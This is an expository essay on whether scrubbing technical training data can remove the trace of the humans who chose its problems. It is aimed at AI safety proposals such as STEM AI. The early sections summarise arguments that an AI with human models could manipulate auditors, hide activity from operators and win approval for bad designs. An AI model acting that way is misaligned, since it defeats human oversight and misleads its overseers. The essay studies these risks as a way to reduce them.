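# What the choice of problems reveals about people in scrubbed technical data, and whether it can be removed

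## Why scrubbed technical data still carries a trace of people

Technical data, such as tables of molecules, libraries of proved theorems, program code and experimental results, exists because people decided what to work on. Some AI safety researchers have proposed training AI systems only on technical data that has been scrubbed, meaning that names, prose, comments, dates and other explicit human traces have been removed from each record. They hope the systems will learn science without learning how people think. Even if no item in a scrubbed corpus mentions anybody, a reader can still learn something about the people who made it from which items it contains and how often they appear. This remaining information is the selection signal, and the chooser is the person, community or hypothetical civilisation whose decisions produced it.

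### Two lists of molecules

In each of two imaginary worlds, chemists have made 100,000 molecules and recorded only the structure, molecular weight and melting point of each. The records are all correct and contain no words. In one world, malaria is common and people treat it. Chemists there found that chloroquine worked and made hundreds of close variants in search of something better, so 400 of the records share chloroquine's core (two fused rings with a nitrogen-bearing group at a particular position). In the other world, nobody treats malaria, and only four records share that core, left over from work on dyes.

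Chloroquine itself is in both lists, and its two records are identical. An inspector who checks entries one at a time for signs of people will pass both lists, so the content of the entries can't distinguish the two worlds. The existence of the chloroquine record can't distinguish them either, though it does carry some information, because chemistry allows an astronomical number of molecules and somebody made this one. Existence would be stronger evidence for a molecule that takes twenty steps to make and appears in only one list, since nobody makes such a molecule by accident.

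The proportion of records that contain the core reveals the malaria world. Suppose the inspector has one of the lists, thinks either world equally likely, and draws a single record at random. If it contains the core, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of the malaria world, because such records are 100 times more common there. If it lacks the core, as at least 99.6% of records do, the odds move by less than half a percent. So most records are almost useless as evidence, but a few hundred are very strong evidence, and no edit to those few hundred would weaken that evidence unless it falsified the chemistry.

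Somebody also chose the table's columns. If the malaria world's list also records how strongly each molecule blocks a certain enzyme, then somebody thought that enzyme worth measuring, and replacing the column's heading with a code number does not hide that. However, the inspector has a description of two worlds to choose between, which a machine learner might lack. A system with one list and no notion of illness would find many similar molecules and would have to work out for itself that their similarity needs an explanation.

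### Why some researchers want systems without human models

A human model is a representation inside an AI system that predicts what people want, believe, approve or do. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) gave several reasons for caution about building advanced AI with human models. They first distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to check whether they are getting it, such as approval or a quick judgement of what looks good. A human model captures the checking procedure. Their example is a machine-learning model that predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A system that optimises against such a model can become very good at getting a yes while the outcome itself gets worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once something optimises for the measure.

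Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry is about audits. Suppose engineers want an AI system to design the mass transit of a new city. They test it on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time it returns designs that look sensible, with metrics and arguments attached. The engineers have to decide whether to go ahead using only human judgement of the trial, because they have no independent measure of what they really want. If the system has no human model, a convincing design is probably convincing because it is good. If it has one, it can also win approval by using knowledge of what convinces people, and the engineers should expect to be fooled to the extent that a convincing bad design is easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers instead of the material. In their terms, a human model raises the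 mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

They admit that leaving out the human model does not solve the problem, because engineers who reject bad-looking designs and debug the system until it passes still select for designs that get past engineers. They consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system.

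Bugs are the other main concern. An implementation error pushes a system's behaviour in an unplanned direction, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that behaviour had little to do with human preferences. Suppose engineers intend a bounded task but mistakenly build a system that optimises without limit, with the sign of its objective reversed. That would be bad if the objective concerned puzzles, and worse if it concerned what people want. Manipulation is a related risk. A good psychological model predicts people's mistakes and the loopholes they overlook, which makes it easier to break into secure systems, hide activity from operators and mislead them. On this view, a small design error could turn a system that models people accurately into one that uses the model against them. Accurately encoded values would also give outsiders something to threaten. The essay adds two more speculative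 risks, that a detailed simulation of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally, and that modelling agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system. Kumar and Garrabrant think the increase in the last risk is small.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue from examples and do not claim that their case is decisive. Whether the safety is worth the lost usefulness remains in dispute. Both of their main reasons apply in degrees, which matters for the selection signal. If the problem is mutual information, a corpus that reveals a little about people should make an audit slightly less independent. But the harm may not grow in proportion to the amount of information. A few bits about which arguments persuade people could matter more than many bits about which diseases they catch. Kumar and Garrabrant also advise modelling humans very well or not at all. A system that pieced together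 a crude human model from the choice of its training problems, without anyone intending it, would fall between these two options.

### STEM AI and the concession about puzzles

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the preference for systems without human models into a training plan called STEM AI (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract science, engineering or mathematics problems, and would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting the inside of a trained network, to check that the model considers nothing outside those subjects. The hope is that the system would be powerful at technical work but much worse at tricking people than one with complex models of their behaviour.

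Hubinger thought the best possible problem-solver of this kind would probably still acquire goals that put it at odds with people, so the plan relies on keeping that behaviour from developing. The sandbox check is not enough, because a model that considers only its sandbox could create further models that look beyond it. Hubinger suggested either preventing the trained model from running any optimisation of its own or making sure that whatever optimisation it runs ignores longer-term consequences. The absence of human models might make either condition easier to enforce. The plan could still yield large benefits from problems such as protein folding, but it could not help with research on aligning AI to people, since its safety comes from the system not modelling people at all.

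Developers in 2026 train leading systems on broad human data, not on scrubbed technical data alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes frontier language models as pretrained on enormous amounts of text, with basic filtering at most leading laboratories. Such models can learn about people directly from their letters, novels and arguments, without inferring anything from a list of molecules. The question of what the choice of problems reveals concerns a proposed kind of system whose designers have already removed every easier source of information about people.

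Hubinger's discussion of STEM AI does not address where the abstract problems would come from. Kumar and Garrabrant had already touched on this in a short passage headed "Implicit Human Models". They wrote that even tasks that seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". The transit system is an obvious case, since people will ride in it. Puzzle solving is a subtler case. They think it carries information about whoever designed the puzzles, and more if the designers tuned the puzzles to stand in for human-centred problems.

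This passage is an early, modest version of the claim that a scrubbed corpus cannot be free of its makers. Its claim is only that some information about them gets through. It contains no measurement, and no claim that the leak is impossible to close or that a learner could build a useful model of humans from it. The later, stronger claim that the signal cannot be removed needs more support than this passage provides. The passage does correctly place the leak in the origin of the tasks, where inspecting any single task will not reveal it.

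### What scrubbing and filtering remove

Scrubbing processes a corpus one record at a time. For a molecule, it deletes the trade name, laboratory, patent number and date, and keeps the structure and measurements. For a theorem, it deletes the name, author and explanatory comment, and keeps the formal statement and proof. For code, it deletes comments and author lines, and replaces variable names, which are often ordinary words, with numbered labels. For an experimental result, it deletes the operator's notes and the timestamp, and keeps the settings and readings.

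Scrubbing turns each record into one scrubbed record, so the number of records in the corpus doesn't change. If scrubbing leaves molecular structures alone, as it must for the data to be useful, the number of records with chloroquine's core stays at 400 in 100,000. The same holds for any other technical feature that scrubbing preserves, so careful scrubbing, which does no harm to the science, preserves the selection of problems exactly.

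Filtering goes further and deletes whole records or passages. Research on it has moved quickly since 2025, though the usual aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score each document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, dropped those above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the margin over chance, with no significant loss on the harmless abilities they tested.

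*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from a less precise method. Its stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. Models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on the remainder kept their general abilities and still had little knowledge of the target subject after as many as 10,000 steps of further training on it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that the missing information explains this durability, and they note that the remaining data can still support knowledge of the removed topic.

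Removing medical content token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) works better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford found that, for their largest model, of 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. They acknowledge that their classifier picks out tokens related to medical knowledge, whereas the real target is any data that makes a model better at medicine, some of which contains no medicine. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during training, likewise treats filtering as a proxy for what a model learns from the data that remains.

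The closest thing to a test on scrubbed data comes from biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn only from amino acid sequences, not text, and compared them with unfiltered models of the same size. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.124 on average, while performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. When they removed only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families. A modest amount of further training on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance. So a filter can remove a topic from data without text if someone has labelled the records by topic, but the remaining sequences still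 come from organisms that people chose to sequence.

None of these teams tried to remove evidence about people, and one of their findings suggests that doing so would be harder than what they did. O'Brien and colleagues compared their success with the weaker results of filtering for toxic or generally harmful text. Those results included their own tests of models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which used a classifier to sort web data by safety before training. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small subset of documents, but not broad tendencies, which it can pick up from almost anywhere. A selection signal in a real corpus isn't confined to a small subset of documents either. The evidence in the malaria list is in a few hundred records, but a real corpus reflects thousands of human concerns at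 once, and each one shifts some of the counts.

People's preference for some problems over others survives filtering because a filter doesn't change the relative frequencies of the records it always keeps. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of records in the corpus that are of type *x*, and *k*(*x*) the probability that the filter keeps such a record. After filtering, the share is *p*(*x*)*k*(*x*), divided by a constant that makes the shares sum to one. If the filter always keeps types *x* and *y*, then *k*(*x*) = *k*(*y*) = 1, and the ratio *p*(*x*)/*p*(*y*) is unchanged. A filter set to catch human traces keeps every correct record that contains no words, so it preserves the preferences of whoever chose the problems among those records.

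A filter could delete the antimalarials, but that would leave clues from every other illness, crop and material that people cared about. It might also leave a noticeable gap. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data could still separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data, and they suspect that the models are distinguishing familiar material from unfamiliar. Their test used labelled examples to draw the line, so it does not show that a model would detect the gap unprompted, let alone infer why someone made it. Thinning the 400 records instead of deleting them would avoid the gap, but someone would first have to decide how many such molecules the list would hold if nobody had preferred them, and that number is not recorded anywhere.

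## Defining what would count as removal

An inspector who does not know how many antimalarials the list would hold if nobody had preferred them needs another test for whether the selection signal is gone. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, proposed one in a short 2022 post called *Side-channels*. He suggested that developers train a system only on inputs that would be just as likely if very different minds, in a universe with different physics, had built the AI. He imagined octopus-like minds made of organosilicon (compounds of carbon and silicon), in a universe where atoms obey the Bohr model, an early theory in which electrons circle the nucleus on fixed orbits. A task-specific system could not learn any particular fact about human psychology, virology or biochemistry from such inputs, because they would fit that universe as well as ours.

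His main example is self-play in Go, where a program learns by playing against itself. Its training games follow only from the rules and its own moves, so octopus programmers with the same rules would get the same kind of games. He suspects this is why many people feel that an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, would still fail to kill them. Another example, a simulator of Newtonian physics filled with semi-rigid objects of randomly generated shapes, gives up some safety for engineering value. The random shapes matter because a simulator stocked with chairs and door handles would teach the same mechanics but also reveal the height of a human knee and the size of a human hand.

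Even Go does not pass davidad's test perfectly, since somebody picked Go, and octopuses might have preferred another game. But the rules, which take about a page to write down, already reveal that choice, and recording more games reveals nothing further about it. Experimental data is harder. Real melting points would be unlikely in a universe of Bohr atoms, so any accurate table of chemistry fails the test regardless of who chose the molecules. A corpus meant to teach chemistry has to reveal chemistry, so the usable version of the test keeps our physics fixed and varies only the choosers. This is weaker than davidad's version, because a system that knows our chemistry may still work out a good deal of biochemistry.

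### The test in terms of mutual information

Let *H* stand for the facts about the choosers and *D* for the corpus. "Just as likely" means that the probability of any given corpus, *P*(*D* | *H* = *h*), is the same for every possible *h*. The mutual information *I*(*H*;*D*) measures how far this condition fails. It is the average over *h* of the KL divergence between *P*(*D* | *H* = *h*) and *P*(*D*), the distribution of corpora when the chooser is unknown. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so removal in davidad's sense means that *I*(*H*;*D*) = 0.

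An inspector cannot apply this test to the file alone. *D* is the corpus as a random outcome, which includes all the corpora that other choosers would have made, and a single fixed file has no mutual information with anything. The inspector therefore also needs a model of what the octopuses would have put in the corpus. The result also depends on the range of *H*. If *H* covers only human cultures, a corpus that is equally likely to come from any of them passes, even if it reveals that the choosers were human.

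Zero mutual information is, however, a very strong guarantee. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can raise its mutual information with anything else. If the corpus carries no information about the choosers, nothing a system computes from the corpus alone can carry any either, including the outputs that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep independent of human judgement. Information can still get in another way, for instance if engineers keep adjusting the system until they like its answers.

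### How evidence adds up across records

Suppose two hypotheses about the people who chose the problems predict different distributions of scrubbed records, *P* and *Q*. Each record *x* multiplies the odds in favour of *P* by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). The KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average natural logarithm of this factor when *P* is correct, measured in nats. If the records are independent, their logarithms add, so the average total for *n* records is *n* times the divergence.

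If the divergence is 0.01 nats, an average record improves the odds by about 1%, which nobody would notice by reading it. After 1,000 independent records the total is 10 nats on average, and *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000, so a reader who began with even odds would put them at about 22,000 to 1. The total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 nats if the evidence is spread thinly over the records, so odds of 250 to 1 or 2 million to 1 would both be unsurprising.

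The malaria list leaks slightly faster. Chloroquine's core appears in 0.4% of records from the malaria world and 0.004% of records from the world without malaria. The presence or absence of the core alone therefore gives a divergence of about 0.0145 nats per record. A random sample of 1,000 records from the malaria world would contain about four with the core, enough to bring the odds to almost 2 million to 1. If the world without malaria is the real one, 1,000 records yield only about 3.8 nats, or odds of 44 to 1, because the reader has to argue from the absence of molecules that would have been rare anyway.

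Scrubbing doesn't change the number of records, *n*, so it can slow the growth of evidence only by bringing *P* and *Q* closer together, and the growth stops only if they become identical. Suppose a thorough scrub cuts the evidence per record from 0.01 nats to 0.0001. The reader then needs 100,000 records to reach the same 10 nats, and public chemistry databases hold many millions. A developer who enlarges the corpus to make the system more capable also adds evidence, which offsets some of the scrubbing.

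Real records are not independent, which can weaken the argument. Close variants of chloroquine, for instance, provide mostly the same evidence. In an extreme case where every decision produces ten identical records, 1,000 records contain only 100 decisions, and the total evidence falls from 10 nats to 1, or odds of 2.7 to 1. The evidence still grows, but with the number of decisions rather than the number of records.

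This running total measures how sure the reader becomes of the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is different from mutual information. A yes-or-no question that starts at even odds involves one bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between its answer and the corpus can't exceed one bit, however many records there are. A corpus has a large mutual information with its choosers only if it reveals the answers to many different questions about them.

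A single record can sometimes rule out a hypothesis. Suppose *Q* is the hypothesis that the choosers never built a nuclear reactor or a particle accelerator. The metal americium exists in usable amounts only because reactors make it, so it lies outside the support of *Q*, the set of items that have a non-zero chance of appearing. One melting point for an americium compound therefore refutes *Q*, and the KL divergence is infinite. This assumes that the reader trusts the record completely. If the reader allows for corrupted or invented entries, the evidence is strong but finite.

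### Why differential privacy does not solve the problem

Computer scientists already have a well-developed way to publish data without exposing the people in it, called differential privacy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes it in detail. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record in a dataset multiplies the probability of any output by at most *e*^ε. When ε is small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell whether a given person took part.

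Differential privacy deliberately allows facts about the whole population to be learned. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical database that teaches researchers that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then raise a smoker's premiums, but it would have done so whether or not he was in the database, so in their view nothing about him has leaked. For the list of molecules, the equivalent finding is "these people have malaria", which the data supports with or without any one chemist's records. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) points out that banning all such inferences would prevent most scientific knowledge from being produced.

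Differential privacy protects small groups, but the protection weakens as the group grows. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020), a procedure that is ε-private for one person is *k*ε-private for *k* people. The two lists of molecules differ by 396 records that contain the core. If ε is 0.1 for a single record, it is 39.6 for all 396, which allows the odds to shift by a factor of about 10¹⁷. A developer could make ε much smaller, but Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, observe that group protection generally leaves useful data only when the group is small relative to the dataset.

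Researchers who study attacks on trained models also conclude that the definition of differential privacy does not cover this risk. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, note that most differentially private methods aim to make aggregate statistics as accurate as possible, and these statistics are what such an attacker wants. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) and *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) reach the same conclusion about the definition.

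Distribution privacy, a related definition that Chen and Ohrimenko adapt from earlier work, comes much closer to davidad's test. The data owner lists pairs of distributions that could have produced the whole dataset and that nobody should be able to tell apart. Any output must then be about as likely under one member of a pair as under the other, within a factor of *e*^ε plus a small allowance. Their example is a government that publishes a census summary while hiding the proportion of people on low incomes. If one pair is "humans chose the problems" and "octopuses chose the problems", and both ε and the allowance are zero, the definition becomes davidad's test.

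Applying it to a scrubbed corpus is harder. Chen and Ohrimenko assume that a domain expert will write down the distributions, but there are no experts on what octopus chemists would make. Their methods also add random noise to numerical summaries, and add more when the summaries from the paired distributions would differ more. A census average can tolerate this, but random changes to a theorem usually make it false. Adding noise to a separate summary wouldn't help either, because the system reads the whole corpus. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) distinguishes hiding a property of one dataset from hiding the distribution behind it. Anyone who can read the malaria list can count the chloroquine relatives in it, so a developer can only hope to break the link between that count and the people who made the list.

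### Whether the signal is irremovable

The evidence survives scrubbing and grows with every record, but this does not prove that the selection signal is irremovable. The argument holds only if *P* and *Q* differ and the reader knows what each predicts.

Some choices would be the same whoever made them. Any chemist who wants to understand matter will record water, and any programmer will eventually have to sort a list. If all intelligent choosers include an item equally often, its presence may be strong evidence that somebody chose it, but it is no evidence about who. Recent work suggests that this overlap could be large in mathematics. *Compression is all you need* (2026) argues that human mathematics is the part of formal mathematics that people can compress by nesting definitions, lemmas and theorems inside one another. It tests the idea on MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of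 such items in a formal proof language. Place notation is a simple example of this compression, since writing a million as single steps from zero takes a million symbols, while writing it in digits takes seven. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) adds that AI agents perhaps a billion times faster than people would also have to keep to compressible mathematics, because they couldn't complete a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps either. If so, octopus mathematicians would also prefer compressible theorems, and that preference would not identify us.

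The overlap is unlikely to be complete, though. *Post-human mathematics* (2013) attributes the short units of human mathematical writing to limited memory, since people work in pieces of a few lines while a computer could handle 100,000 pages. Minds with better memories might prove similar theorems in much longer pieces, in which case the length of our lemmas would be evidence about us. Base ten probably isn't universal among minds that calculate, though place notation may be. We have no body of non-human mathematics to check these guesses against.

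Convergence also comes in degrees. In the comments under *Side-channels*, davidad and a reader discussed the formats in which computers store numbers. davidad thought binary was "convergently natural", and he expected at least 10% of alien computers to share a finer detail, a special treatment of values very close to zero. The reader replied that every such decision adds a few bits and that they add up. Both can be right, because if all human machines have a feature and 10% of alien machines do, seeing it multiplies the odds of a human origin by 10, which is 3.3 bits. A dozen independent details like that would give about 40 bits. Still, the shared-choice objection makes the developer's task easier, because a corpus can be free of information about humans in particular without looking random.

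The missing-hypothesis objection is that if a system reading the data has no notion of illness, it can't work out the odds of a world with malaria, because it lacks that hypothesis. Suri and Evans define an attacker as someone who already knows the general kind of data and compares candidate distributions, and they say such an attacker needs "hypotheses worth testing".

Xu and colleagues formalize the idea that information can be present but useless. An intercepted coded message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decode it, but it doesn't help a reader who can't decode it. They therefore define information relative to a family of predictors *V* available to the reader. The usable information in *X* about *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* lowers the smallest prediction loss that any member of *V* can achieve. An encrypted text contains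 almost no usable information for ordinary language-processing methods, but much more once it is decrypted. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a similar measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, which excludes unpredictable content such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

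This is a good reason to doubt that a given learner will use the selection signal, but the signal is still in the corpus. A larger system might decode what a smaller one could not. A system that predicts the molecule list well must also have learned the excess of chloroquine relatives as a statistical fact, and a later user who mentions malaria might supply the missing hypothesis. In his test, davidad judges inputs by what a reader could infer from them on a "Solomonoff-style prior", an idealised starting point that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more to simpler ones, so the reader never lacks a hypothesis. Usable information depends on the reader's abilities, but even that measure may overestimate what a real learner can infer, because it assumes the best predictor in the family. Finding that predictor would normally take many corpora labelled with their choosers, whereas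 a system in training sees one corpus, from one civilisation.

### Strict, budgeted and practical removal

How much of the signal can be removed depends on which of these considerations count. The strict standard requires a corpus to carry no information about the people who chose its problems, *I*(*H*;*D*) = 0, regardless of the reader's abilities. Privacy researchers call this perfect privacy. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes the interesting case, where the released data is independent of the secret but still carries some information about the original data. *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (2015) finds that this is possible only when the secret is "weakly independent" of the original data, which roughly means that the evidence from different kinds of record can cancel out.

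Suppose the malaria world's records are 30% antimalarials, 10% dyes and 60% salts, and the other world's are 10% antimalarials, 30% dyes and 60% salts. A list that records only whether each compound is a salt would show 60% salts in both worlds, so it would reveal nothing about malaria but still contain a little chemistry. Informative data drawn from human choices can therefore be clean. But this example works only because the developer knew the shares in both worlds and discarded the distinction between dyes and antimalarials. It would fail if a third world with 70% salts were also possible, because the list would then differ between worlds.

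The budgeted standard allows a leak of at most *k* bits, *I*(*H*;*D*) ≤ *k*. With a million records that are independent given the chooser, a developer can stay within ten bits by keeping each record's information about the choosers below a hundred-thousandth of a bit. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) connect such a budget to harm in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*. They prove that if an adversary's loss from a bad guess lies between −*L* and *L*, seeing the data can reduce the adversary's expected loss by at most 2√2 · *L* · √*I*, where *I* is the leak in nats. The square root makes this a weak guarantee. With *L* = 1, a leak of 0.01 nats allows a reduction of up to 0.28. Above half a nat, or 0.72 bits, the limit exceeds 2, which is the largest reduction possible anyway. So a developer who allows several bits can't rely on this theorem and has to judge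 which bits are likely to leak.

Mutual information is also an average, so it can be small even if a rare output reveals a great deal. A process that reveals a random 1,000-bit description of its makers once in a thousand runs, and otherwise reveals nothing, has a mutual information of one bit. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) warns that such an average suits a channel used many times but not an adversary who sees a single output, and it describes an alternative based on how much the output improves the chance of guessing the secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that requiring a small maximal leakage, which takes the worst case over everything the reader might want to guess, is stricter than requiring a small mutual information. The same process has a maximal leakage of about 990 bits. A developer who trains one system on one corpus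 should probably set the budget in maximal leakage, or in the ε of distribution privacy, which limits how far the corpus can shift the odds between any listed pair of choosers.

Under the practical standard, the corpus may contain any amount of information about people as long as the trained system forms no usable model of people. Work on erasing concepts from neural networks offers a way to test this. *LEACE* (2023) uses a notion called guardedness, in which a representation guards a concept against a class of predictors if none of them can use it to predict the concept better than a constant guess would. An inspector could likewise check whether any predictor from an agreed class, given the system's internal states, beats a constant guess at predicting what people would approve of.

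An attribute counts as removed only for a particular class of classifier and a particular use. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that even when log-linear models, a simple kind of classifier, cannot predict a yes-or-no attribute directly from a representation, the attribute can still leak through a later classifier that sorts the same representations into several categories. When the later task has only two categories, the leak is provably limited. A scrubbed system might therefore pass every probe in the laboratory but leak the attribute when someone builds another system on top of it.

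If the corpus is a system's only source of information about people, a corpus that meets the strict standard also meets the practical one, because usable information is zero when two things are independent. A corpus that meets the budgeted standard may still fail the practical one, since the few bits allowed may be the ones a system needs to model people. A corpus can also exceed any reasonable budget and still meet the practical standard, for example if it carries thousands of bits about human diseases but never leads a system to represent a person. The practical standard is the closest to the original reason for scrubbing, since Kumar and Garrabrant worried about systems that predict and exploit human judgement. It is also the only one of these that an experimenter can test without guessing what octopuses would have chosen, although failing to find a human model is weaker evidence than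 a proof that the corpus could not have supplied one.

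## Measuring the trace in experiments, molecules, theorems and programs

Developers can measure the selection signal in a corpus before training a system on it. They can look for a human model only after training, which is expensive. Researchers have measured the signal carefully for one family of chemical experiments, but only in part for molecules, theorems and programs.

### A procedure for measuring it

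The analyst first builds a reference distribution by defining the set of items that could have existed and giving each a probability. The analyst then measures how unevenly the corpus covers that set, rules out causes other than human choice, and states what the remaining unevenness shows about the people who chose the items.

A molecule can be common in a corpus because many chemists tried to make it or because it forms easily, so the second cause has to be ruled out before its frequency is credited to chemists' choices. Let *a*(*x*) be the share of attempts that chemists devote to molecule *x*, and *s*(*x*) the chance that an attempt succeeds and ends up in the corpus. The molecule's share of the corpus is then proportional to *a*(*x*)*s*(*x*). A list of molecules shows only this product, so the analyst has to measure the success rates separately and divide them out to recover the share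 of attempts.

Skipping this step can reverse the conclusion. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from protein crystals. Chemists crystallise proteins by adding other substances, and 36% of the entries in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, report using polyethylene glycol. Chemists would seem to favour it strongly if the reference distribution gave dozens of additives equal shares. But its true success rate is 59%, so Jia and colleagues took the 36% to mean that chemists use it too little.

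### Amines in metal oxide crystals

Jia and colleagues carry out the whole procedure in the main study. Amines are organic molecules built around nitrogen. When chemists heat one in water under pressure with the right metal compounds, a metal oxide can crystallise around it, and changing the amine can change the crystal's structure. Publishers require chemists to deposit these structures in the Cambridge Structural Database, so the database is a fair record of what they have made and published.

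It contained 5,010 such structures with 415 different amines. The 70 most common amines, 17% of the total, appeared in 3,947 structures, or 79%. The other 345 amines shared the remaining 1,063. A popular amine therefore appeared in about 56 structures on average, and any other amine in about three. (The paper's methods section gives a smaller total of 4,152 structures after exclusions, so these counts are probably best taken as approximate.)

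The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, summarises this kind of imbalance. It is zero if every amine appears equally often and approaches one if a single amine accounts for every appearance. Here it is 0.654. It would be about 0.16 if chemists had chosen one of the 415 amines uniformly at random for each structure.

The KL divergence, the average evidence per record, gives the same result in the units of the previous section. Sorting the structures only by whether their amine is among the top 70 yields about 0.92 nats per structure against a uniform random choice. Eleven independent structures would take a reader from even odds to more than 20,000 to 1. The malaria list, at 0.0145 nats per record, needed hundreds of records. However, this is only evidence that the amines were not chosen uniformly at random, and does not yet reveal anything about people.

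Jia and colleagues then tried to rule out every explanation except human influence. Chemists have run these reactions for more than 50 years, and none of the usual ingredients or conditions causes problems with pressure or corrosion, so the popular amines are not just the ones that laboratories can handle. To test whether cost or availability explained the pattern, they assembled 55 amines of varied structure, of which 27 were popular, 16 were unpopular and 12 did not appear in the database. Major suppliers sold all 55 in five-gram quantities, and prices collected in November 2018 did not differ significantly between the groups.

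This check covers only 43 of the 415 amines in the database, and it concerns what chemists could buy in 2018, while many of the structures are older. Suppliers also stock what chemists order, so a shortage of some amine would partly result from chemists' earlier choices.

Purpose was harder to exclude. Chemists might concentrate on a few amines because those give materials with useful properties. Jia and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that varied functions come from varied structures, so chemists looking for useful materials should have tried the widest range of amines. But a chemist who wanted one particular property could reasonably stay with one group of amines. They also count purpose among the non-human causes, which suits their question about biased data but not the question of what a corpus reveals about people. If people made certain crystals because they wanted certain materials,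 that is a fact about them that scrubbing was supposed to hide. So if the argument about purpose fails, the selection signal reveals more than they suggest.

The researchers ran an experiment to test the last alternative explanation, that popular amines crystallise more easily. For each of the 55 amines, they generated ten reactions, randomly varying the acidity and the amount of amine around values from the literature, and they carried out 548 of these reactions. The students who scored the products did not know which amines were popular. A reaction counted as a success if it produced single crystals larger than about 0.01 millimetres, roughly the size a chemist needs to determine a structure and publish it.

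At least one of the ten reactions succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). If popularity had no bearing on success, the popular amines would still do at least this much worse about 26% of the time. With so few amines, the trial can't exclude an advantage of about ten percentage points for the popular ones, but an advantage of that size couldn't explain why a popular amine appears in 18 times as many structures as one of the others. If the measured success rates are right, attempts favored popular amines by about 22 to 1, even more than the published structures do.

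The trials covered only vanadium borates, while the database counts cover many metals, so the conclusion about the rest is an extrapolation. A similar pattern appears among the metal borates in the database, however. The team also had records of 557 vanadium borate reactions that three students had run over three years before the study began, and these had not been filtered by success or publication. Nearly all were run at pH 8, and the amounts of amine were unevenly distributed. The random reactions succeeded over a wide pH range, though more often at higher pH.

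The result still depends on the reference distribution, which here gives equal weight to 415 amines that somebody had already used successfully. It leaves out amines that nobody had used, and the 12 in the trial show that such amines exist and are for sale. Including them would change the result even if the crystals stayed the same. Adding one unused amine for every used one would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.654 to 0.83. Adding nine for every used one would raise it to 0.97, and would raise the evidence per structure from 0.92 nats to 3.2.

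### Habit or preference

Jia and colleagues conclude by elimination that people caused the imbalance, but they decline to say what kind of human influence was responsible. On a log-log plot of each amine's frequency against its rank, the points are consistent with a power law. They connect this with preferential attachment, in which things become more popular because they are already popular, as when highly cited papers attract more citations.

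Preferential attachment does not require chemists to prefer any particular amine. In a model without such preferences, a chemist tries an unused amine about one time in twelve, the rate needed to reach 415 amines in 5,010 structures, and otherwise copies the amine from a past structure chosen at random. Under the standard formula for this process, the most common 17% of amines would appear in about 89% of the structures. The real figure is 79%, so pure copying would produce a more uneven corpus than the one chemists made.

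This doesn't show that chemists only copied. A power law could also arise if they liked some amines much more than others, and an early preference could start a fashion that later chemists followed without sharing that preference. Jia and colleagues give the example of symmetrical molecules. If chemists favour them, they may find symmetry pleasing, or they may just remember symmetrical shapes more easily when planning the next experiment. Both explanations would produce the same unbalanced dataset, and it would be hard to tell which was right even in a psychology laboratory.

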